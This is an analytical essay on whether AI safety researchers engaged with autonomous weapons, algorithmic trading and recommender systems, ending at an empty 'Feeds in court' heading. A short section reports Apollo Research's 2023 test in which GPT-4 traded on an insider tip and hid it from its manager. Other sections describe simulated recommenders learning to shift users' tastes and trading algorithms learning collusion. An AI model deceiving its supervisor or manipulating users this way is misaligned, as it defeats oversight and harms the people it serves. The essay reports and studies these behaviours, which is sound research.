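The docket of the Washington case lists fifteen final briefs from outsiders supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, former heads of the armed services and several technology trade groups. Their reasons varied. Trade groups, for example, told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

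The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots do not appear in the Washington docket. Law360 lists a brief from "human rights and technology justice organizations" in the California case, so some campaigners did take part. Not filing a brief is weak evidence of indifference, since the courts were ruling on procurement law and free speech, not on whether anyone should build autonomous weapons.

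Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

Their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". On May 1, DW reported, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their systems on classified networks. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

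Some people close to the safety field thought Anthropic had conceded too much. On an effective altruism forum, commenters on the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) discussed why its objection to surveillance covered only Americans. One of them, Pablo, also opposed mass surveillance of anyone, but complained that the critics often ignored the hard trade-offs Anthropic faced.

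### What the companies had agreed to build

The contracts show how much military work Anthropic had accepted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in military conflict at Cambridge, said the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

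The Pentagon was also paying for the companies' knowledge of AI risk. The Intercept reported that the contracts called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted that the companies were as good at this as described in the contracts.

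At the same time, the Pentagon sought a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request does not prove that the final contract required this. Still, the Pentagon was asking one company for fewer refusals while paying several to warn it about risks.

These contracts make it hard to describe the dispute as one between a safety company and the military. Anthropic had agreed to help the armed forces fight, and Amodei boasted in his statement that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic objected to two uses out of a great many. Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts in the same programme.

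### A safety issue or a contract issue?

Anthropic had come to see autonomous weapons as a safety issue by the field's own definition. Amodei's 2016 paper treated them as a form of abuse, which other researchers should study. In 2026 he treated them as a possible source of accidents, because a language model might attack the wrong people. On that view, research on reliability applies to weapons as much as to an office-cleaning robot. Support for Anthropic from employees at other companies shows that the concern was not limited to Anthropic.

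There is much less evidence that the field as a whole took up the subject. The Washington ruling was based on Anthropic's control over its product, and Lin's was based largely on how the government had treated the company. Neither court decided whether Claude could safely choose whom to kill. Amodei had offered joint research on that question, but no such project followed. The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon from the start, so the dispute publicized them but added no new policy. Most of the public argument was about whether the government could punish a company for keeping them.

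The dispute gave some support to the old worry, which Aguirre had rejected, that opposing autonomous weapons would antagonise the military. Anthropic was not asking for a ban and had said the weapons might one day be necessary, yet Hegseth accused it of "defective altruism" and tried to cut it off from every military contractor. A researcher who hopes to advise the Pentagon on other risks now has a concrete reason to be careful about autonomous weapons. But the briefs show that a company in Anthropic's position can attract support from civil libertarians, business groups and retired commanders.

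The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month. The outcome resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks, because one supplier's limits cannot keep language models out of autonomous weapons if another supplier will accept the work. A lasting limit would have to come from Congress, a treaty or an agreement among the suppliers.

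## Why did algorithmic trading stay with financial regulators?

Many safety researchers had a reason to leave autonomous weapons to others, since somebody intends the harm those weapons do, but that reason did not apply to trading programs. On May 6, 2010, programs that placed orders without human approval were involved in the Flash Crash, which wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody intended the crash, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later took unintended harm from badly designed AI as its whole subject. Yet safety writers mostly used the crash as an example, while financial regulators investigated it and changed the rules.

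### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The crash started in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) described it in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time".

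A busy market can usually absorb a large sale, so the rule looks sensible, but trading volume measures only how often contracts change hands and can be high even when few buyers want to keep them. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, these programs sold the contracts mainly to similar programs, which sold them on again like a "hot potato".

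Suppose trading totals 10,000 contracts a minute, so the fund's program sells 900. If the trading firms then pass contracts among themselves until the total reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, although nobody outside those firms wants to buy more than before.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange stops matching buyers with sellers when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to rise.

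Some individual shares kept falling for a while. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels, some at one cent or $100,000 a share. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m., and the exchanges and regulators cancelled those trades that evening.

None of these programs had a goal of its own. The fund's program was not goal-directed, since it would have kept selling its 9% whatever that did to the price. The high-frequency programs were closer to being goal-directed, because their owners built them to make a profit, but they don't seem to have done anything unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every account that traded E-minis that day and on the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as it had earlier in the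 week. Together, the firms that bought and resold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell more than twelve times that number.

Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and also blamed bad economic news from Europe. This makes the crash a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. But the fund's program on its own would also fit *Concrete Problems*, because its designers gave it a poor measure of what they cared about, much as if they had rewarded a cleaning robot for seeing no mess.

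Two years later, an ordinary software error at a single firm, Knight Capital, caused a loss of over $460 million. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's system was processing 212 small customer orders on August 1, 2012, when it sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes, buying and selling more than 397 million shares. The SEC also found that before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, and nobody had acted on them.

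### A digression and a grant

Bostrom discussed the Flash Crash in a text box in *Superintelligence* and called it a "digression". He wrote that the trading programs were "not particularly intelligent or sophisticated" and that the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. He did not call the programs tools. Just before introducing automated trading, he wrote that what mattered for his purposes was whether a system had narrow abilities or could solve many kinds of problem.

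He still thought the crash had lessons for his readers. Simple programs can produce complicated effects when they interact, and a program will keep following a sensible-looking instruction when it no longer makes sense. He also noted that automation ended the crash, because the exchange had installed a safeguard in advance for events too fast for people to handle. This is a difficulty for Karnofsky's tool AI, which relies on a person having time to read the plan.

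Later safety writers drew other lessons from the crash. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as a precedent for people losing control gradually, since the market had become dependent on fast programs over years before prices collapsed in minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the crash to show why testing one system at a time isn't enough. A common learning method that reliably settles on the best strategy when one program uses it alone may keep cycling through strategies when several programs use it against each other.

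*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) comes closest to drawing the boundary that the hypothesis predicts. It notes that "algorithms - and not AI agents" exploited the market's temporary imbalances during the 2010 crash, but still includes the crash as a case study. It uses the distinction to argue that AI agents would have more flexible ways of doing the same thing, or might even destabilise a market on purpose.

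At least one AI safety funder paid for research on the risks of algorithmic trading. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $200,000 grant for Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, to study AI threats to the financial system, as part of a programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) describes his plan to simulate markets full of trading programs, search for weaknesses and use the results to design better rules. Wellman also wrote a workshop paper with Uday Rajan on the ethics of autonomous trading agents.

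In June 2016 Wellman presented this work at a colloquium held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group whose plans had started the argument over tool AI. The slides, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), include an example of how speed creates problems. A trader in New York splits an order among several exchanges. The first part arrives in Weehawken, New Jersey, where high-frequency traders see it and have about 200 millionths of a second to beat the rest of the order to the other exchanges. Wellman suggested that exchanges could match orders once a second instead of continuously, which would make such a small lead worthless.

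Wellman also ranked what a trading program might do as it became more capable:

1. It looks for price differences between markets and profits from them.
2. It moves prices to make those differences larger.
3. It creates new opportunities, for example by inventing financial products.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

This research agenda concerned autonomous software with increasing initiative, and safety organisations were willing to fund it and listen. In 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley, publicised two more of Wellman's talks in *Michael Wellman Talks on the Ethics of Autonomous Trading Agents* (2018). But Wellman's case to safety researchers was partly that studying trading would be good practice. He told Kumar he hoped to learn lessons "that we can then later apply when the superintelligence comes along". Aguirre later made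 a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Both arguments give researchers little reason to stay with the subject if better practice is available elsewhere, and by the 2020s safety researchers could experiment directly on language models.

### What regulators did

Regulators responded quickly to the 2010 crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a preliminary report from 12 days after the crash, full findings from September 30, and an advisory committee's recommendations from the following February. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new circuit breaker that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.

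The SEC also adopted a "market access rule" in 2010 that requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. Knight Capital was the first firm punished under the rule and was fined $12 million (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). A broker can comply by checking orders before they leave its system. A check that blocked orders above a certain total could have stopped Knight's program early, even before anyone knew what was wrong with it.

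Such controls work without anyone having to decide whether a program is intelligent or an agent. A limit on order size has the same effect on a fixed rule, a learning algorithm and a person who types an extra zero. Safety researchers were looking for ways to give a machine the right goals, but regulators could do a lot by limiting how much any trader's mistake could harm a market.

Laws against market manipulation are harder to apply to software because they depend on intent. American law defines spoofing as making an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts. Wellman's slides include a British regulator's record of spoofing by the trader Michael Coscia. He placed an order to buy 17 lots (the market's standard unit) at 115.86, then three orders to sell a total of 261 lots at slightly higher prices. The large sell orders made a fall in price look likely, and other traders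 soon sold Coscia the 17 lots. He then cancelled the three sell orders and placed an order to sell 17 lots at 115.88, with false buy orders for 309 lots to push the price up. That worked too, and the whole sequence took 0.609 seconds.

A person who deliberately spoofs a market, placing orders they plan to cancel in order to mislead other traders, is breaking the law. A learning program might discover the same tactic by trial and error, without anyone intending to deceive. Wellman's group reproduced spoofing in a simulated market and wanted to know whether programs could learn it. Euronews (2025) asked who is responsible when a trading program behaves maliciously without a human intending it. One person it interviewed suggested asking developers to build circuit breakers into AI tools, so that a program would stop before it could manipulate the market.

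### Collusion without an agreement

Economists have found a similar problem with collusion. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put learning algorithms into a simulated market to see whether they would compete. In each round the algorithms are given an asset's true value, while the market maker sets the price by estimating that value from the total orders. Other traders buy and sell at random, which makes the value harder to estimate. An algorithm that buys x units of an asset worth v at price p earns a profit of (v − p)x. But buying pushes the price up towards v, so each algorithm's purchases reduce what all of them can earn.

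A simplified example shows why they might hold back. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its price, two traders know this, and every 1,000 units they buy raises the price by $1.

| Units bought by A | Units bought by B | Profit per unit | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $4.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $4.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

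Competition leads to the first row, where neither trader can do better by changing only their own order. Both would prefer the second row, but then each is tempted to cheat, as A does in the third. Human traders might solve this by secretly agreeing to buy 3,000 each.

The algorithms in the experiments couldn't communicate. Each used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, and kept a table that estimated how profitable each size of trade would be in each situation. After every trade it updated one entry:

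new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

α controls how fast new experience replaces old, and ρ controls how much weight later profits get. The algorithm tries many trades at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market sets prices.

Across a wide range of conditions, the algorithms earned more than they would have by competing. They did this in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and plenty of investors ignored news, because the last price then showed whether everybody had held back. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, and the aggressive rounds worked as a punishment. In the simplified example, cheating gains $2,250 once but loses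 $2,000 in every round of renewed competition, so two such rounds make it unprofitable.

When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the algorithms still avoided trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. If random traders happened to buy at the same time as an algorithm that was buying aggressively, the price rose sharply and the algorithm lost a lot of money. It then underestimated the value of aggressive trading and rarely tried it again, so the error lasted. A lucky profit had no such lasting effect, because the algorithm repeated the trade and corrected its estimate. Dou and colleagues call this second route "artificial stupidity" and the first "artificial intelligence".

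Both routes made prices less accurate and made it harder for others to trade without moving the price. But competition law offers little help. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, because people usually need to communicate to keep up a conspiracy, but these algorithms left no messages. Enforcement is even harder in financial markets because traders also have lawful reasons to talk to each other.

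Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", arguing that a secret agreement requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. The objection is strongest against the second route, in which no algorithm punishes another and each undervalues aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier research would not call this collusion either. But an investor who gets a worse price loses money whatever the cause. A more important limitation is that the experiments used a simulated market, so they do not show that real trading firms' algorithms behave this way.

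Speed makes the possibility of collusion more serious. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two shops whose prices were set by algorithms and found that the algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made undercutting for one round unprofitable. That many rounds would take 137 years if prices changed daily, but about 14 hours if they changed once a second. Trading is a different problem from setting shop prices, but trading programs act far more often than once a second.

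### An insider trade by a language model

The trading experiment best known among safety researchers was about deception rather than algorithmic trading. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had the language model GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that nobody had told the model to lie, but disputes that it formed an intention to deceive. On this view, the model was continuing a story that the prompt had begun. The rate of illegal trading changed substantially with the model's instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging.

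GPT-4 and the algorithms in Dou and colleagues' market both traded without approval, and nobody had instructed either to do anything wrong, so autonomy can't explain why safety researchers would be more interested in GPT-4. The algorithms' behaviour is arguably worse for a market, because it affects prices round after round, whereas one insider trade mostly affects whoever is on the other side of it.

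The likelier reason is that a general-purpose model misled the person supervising it. A model that misleads its supervisor about a trade might also do so about a medical record or a safety test, so the experiment was relevant to people with no interest in finance. An algorithm that has learned to hold back its orders can't do anything else. Bostrom drew the same contrast between narrow and general systems in 2014. However, the apparent deception also mattered, and it comes closer to volition than anything the trading algorithms did. The comparison therefore gives some support to a version of the hypothesis in which safety researchers pay attention to machines that seem to have intentions.

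### Central banks and AI agents

Trading firms are now starting to use AI agents too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the change as a move from automating the execution of human decisions to automating the decisions themselves. It also points out that the usual reassurance that markets cope well with foolish traders depends on the traders' errors being independent, so that one person's mistaken purchase offsets another's mistaken sale. Traders who all rely on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time.

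In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In a speech that autumn, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion, including over trading strategies (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*).

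In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned of collusion between trading agents as well as volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the possibility that agents managing people's savings could move deposits out of a troubled bank faster than the bank could respond (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*).

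These are mostly warnings about possible harm, but they show that financial authorities have continued to lead work on the subject as the software has become more agent-like. If safety researchers had been waiting for the software to become agentic, they would probably be leading this work by now. They have written about the risks of interacting agents, but it is central banks that are assessing those risks for actual markets.

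### Who had the records?

Financial regulators had a head start on algorithmic trading, for reasons unrelated to how anyone defined an agent. They published their full findings on the Flash Crash in September 2010, when the AI safety field barely existed. That was eight months before Karnofsky and Tallinn's phone call.

Regulators also had the data. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow each account through the crash only because all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The commission reviewed how they presented the confidential records. Wellman told Kumar that academics had to "reverse engineer" what trading firms were doing. A safety researcher who found a dangerous pattern in a simulation would still have needed the SEC or an exchange to check whether it occurred in a real market and to act on it.

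One weakness of this explanation is that no safety writer mentioned here gave the existence of regulators as a reason for staying away. Wellman also thought the regulators were "really outgunned" on technology, which would have been a reason to help them. The limited damage probably mattered as well. Most prices recovered within 36 minutes of the fund's first sale, so people who worry about human extinction had little reason to make such an event a high priority.

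Even so, the regulators' head start, records and legal powers are a much better explanation than agency for who did the work. Neither those advantages nor agency explains why Bostrom called the crash a digression. His stated reason was that the programs weren't very intelligent.

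## Were recommender systems treated as a safety problem?

Stuart Russell took unintelligent programs more seriously than Bostrom had. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, to show that a simple program with the wrong objective can already do great damage.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes Russell's argument at length. Social media companies typically design recommender systems to get as many clicks as possible. Russell thought a system could get more clicks by changing people until they became easier to predict than by showing them what they already like. He argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system would push users towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the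 consequences of what he called "a few lines of code".

### Why it might pay to change someone's tastes

Suppose a video service can show a new user one of two items in each round. Users click on item A 50% of the time. They click on item B 30% of the time for the first ten rounds and 80% of the time after that, because they have acquired a taste for it.

| Rounds | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
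|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |

A system that plans one round ahead shows A every time, so it collects no data on how many clicks B would have brought later. A system that plans 100 rounds ahead shows B and gets 50% more clicks. B overtakes A in the seventeenth round, so any system that plans at least that far ahead can get more clicks by changing the user's tastes.

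Many learning systems have no last round. Instead, their designers choose a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and each click counts for γ times as much as a click one round earlier. In this example, B is the better choice when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.4, or when γ is above about 0.912. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.92 therefore switches the system from showing A to showing B, and an engineer could make that change without thinking about anybody's tastes.

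The system can do this without volition or any concept of a mind or a preference. Its makers built it to collect clicks, and it needs only records in which people who saw a lot of B clicked more later. The change may be harmful or harmless, depending on whether B is, for example, conspiracy videos or jazz.

### Three simulations

Researchers tested the argument in experiments, all with simulated users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether making a system short-sighted is enough to prevent the problem. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the system behaves as if it did not, as with the system that always shows A.

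Krueger and colleagues' simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own past choices. If it defects, it earns half a point more in the current round but loses a whole point in the next one. The program was set to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added a method that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups of copies often learned to cooperate. Each copy was still set to maximise only its current score, but selection favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

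Krueger and colleagues found something similar on a simulated news site, where users grew more interested in whatever topic the site put first and gradually left if they disliked it. The selection method made the site's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had programmed users to change in these ways, so the result doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It shows that engineers can deliberately choose a short-sighted algorithm and then accidentally bring the incentive back. A company that runs two versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with more clicks is arguably doing this. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the copies between groups of users, so that none could benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

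Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used Q-learning, the same method as in the trading experiments on collusion. Their program recommended 30 political articles to each user, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, based on research into polarisation, that seeing the other side's articles makes people more attached to their own side.

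With a left-wing user, the program used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists centrist articles because it couldn't polarise them. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the program with a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. The rule did about as well, so the program gained little by manipulating people, but it learned to do so each time they retrained it.

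Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tried to measure and reduce the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored each recommender's choices by how engaging they would be to users with three sets of tastes: those the users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

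| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but from content that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that would matter to a company that sells advertising. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted people's tastes somewhat. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the planner would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

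These authors clearly thought they were working on safety. Krueger and colleagues thanked the AI safety teams at DeepMind and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre in Oxford. Their co-author Jan Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI. Kasirzadeh and Evans called user tampering a "safety concern" and listed both "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" as keywords. The disagreement was about whether many other people should work on the problem too.

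### An attempt to start a cause

In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that effective altruists should make recommenders one of their priorities. They considered a recommender aligned if it served what its users would want if they had more information and time to think. Such a system might let a user say "I want to get fit" and adjust its suggestions slightly, or ask users once a month how they want to divide their time between politics and sport.

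Vendrov and Nixon estimated the scale of the problem as follows:

1. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year.
2. If a better recommender made that time just 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually.
3. Fewer than 100 people in the world were working full-time on the problem.

80,000 Hours' system for comparing causes gave climate change a score of 20 and risks from AI a score of 27. Vendrov and Nixon gave recommenders 20 to 23 for the direct benefits and 23 to 26 for the indirect benefits to AGI safety. The second range was based on a guess that solving the problem for recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of it for AGI. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

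Vendrov and Nixon mainly argued that working on recommenders would be good practice for working on AGI. Wellman presented trading the same way to people worried about AGI, as Aguirre did autonomous weapons. It was a fairly good argument in 2019. Recommenders had billions of users whose wishes were hard to specify, and hostile governments were constantly trying to manipulate the systems. Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection was that companies would eventually solve the problem without help, since people would pay for a recommender that served them well.

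Forum readers received the essay warmly, and it won a prize there. One commenter, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender, was puzzled because users surely preferred its suggestions to random ones, so in that sense it was already aligned. The engineer asked how anyone would measure the rest. Another reader, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted, suggested asking whether people were better off with the system than without it. The engineer pointed out that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a company gave them the documentaries and they cancelled their subscriptions, the engineer argued, it would be hard to say which choice showed what they really wanted.

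Vendrov and Nixon had hoped for a research field of 10 to 30 people over three to five years. Other people also tried to recruit for the cause. *Short-Term AI Alignment as a Priority Cause* argued in 2020 that an aligned recommender could direct donors to better charities and help people with depression. In December 2020, a reader who had read the earlier posts was still seeking collaborators, in a post titled *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast with Tristan Harris*. By then, 80,000 Hours had linked to Vendrov and Nixon's essay in a list of problems beyond its current priorities.

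Some of the work continued outside effective altruism. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) collected cases in which companies had changed their recommenders to serve values such as well-being or accuracy, and looked to alignment research for better methods. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, held a workshop that produced the first bibliography on the subject. The Partnership's *Beyond Engagement* lists proposals such as surveying users about what they value and letting them choose between competing feeds. Jonathan Stray went on to study recommenders at CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. The research programme was small, and nothing suggests that AI safety funders ever treated it as a priority.

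### A researcher who cited agency

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter about the field, made the fullest case against prioritizing work on recommender systems. In comments on the Alignment Forum, he responded to the claim that such work would help with AGI by saying that people who care about alignment should work on alignment directly. He also wrote that the core feature of alignment is that the AI system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations it has not met before, "which is not the case with recommender systems". This second reason is the closest thing to direct evidence for the hypothesis about tools and agents.

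One of the essay's authors replied that companies were training a small but growing share of recommenders by reinforcement learning, and that such systems could carry out new and complicated sequences of actions to reach a goal. Shah doubted this because he thought most reinforcement learning systems just repeated what had worked before, with possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

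This exchange only partly supports the hypothesis. Shah argued that research on recommenders would teach people little about AGI, but he never said that harm done by a recommender doesn't count. He put more weight on a different objection, that nobody had shown recommenders to be doing much harm, though he didn't claim they were harmless. Two of the four links that Vendrov and Nixon gave as evidence were news articles. In an 80,000 Hours podcast, the host had told Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, that bad things also happen on WhatsApp, which has no recommender. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, but Shah thought this reply missed the point.

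In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative". But according to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in that winter's BBC Reith Lectures that recommender algorithms had changed what people take in more successfully than any dictator in history.

### What experiments on real feeds found

Better evidence began to arrive in 2023, from experiments that Meta had let outside academics run on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' usual feed for three months with one that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the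 platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not change measurably.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed 23,377 people about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and belief. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects bigger than about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found similar results for YouTube. They built a realistic copy of the site and manipulated its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. Short exposure to a "filter bubble" had little effect on participants' opinions.

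These findings are evidence against the stronger version of Russell's claim, but they have weaknesses. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the study did not compare the chronological feed with the normal algorithm. The study also lasted only three months, while participants had already spent years on the platform.

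Later experiments on X did find effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension, which didn't require the company's permission. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy, and moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared this to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

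In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching had no significant effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. People who switched the algorithm off did not become less conservative, apparently because it had already led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing. If that also happens on Facebook, it would help explain why turning the algorithm off there in 2020 changed so little.

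Even the positive results only partly support Russell's argument that recommender systems learn to change what people want because doing so brings more clicks later. The experiments on X support the claim that a feed can change what people want, though the effects are modest. None of them tests whether the system learned to do this to get more clicks later. Angry posts get clicks immediately, so a system optimized only for the next click would show them too. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed treated angry replies as a sign that the user wanted more of the same, which is a simpler fault than learning to change users' preferences.

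To study effects on mental health, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations and those who left Instagram by 0.04, compared with people who left for only a week. These average effects are small, and they come from leaving the whole product, including its friends and photographs, so they can't show what the recommender alone did.

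### Feeds in court

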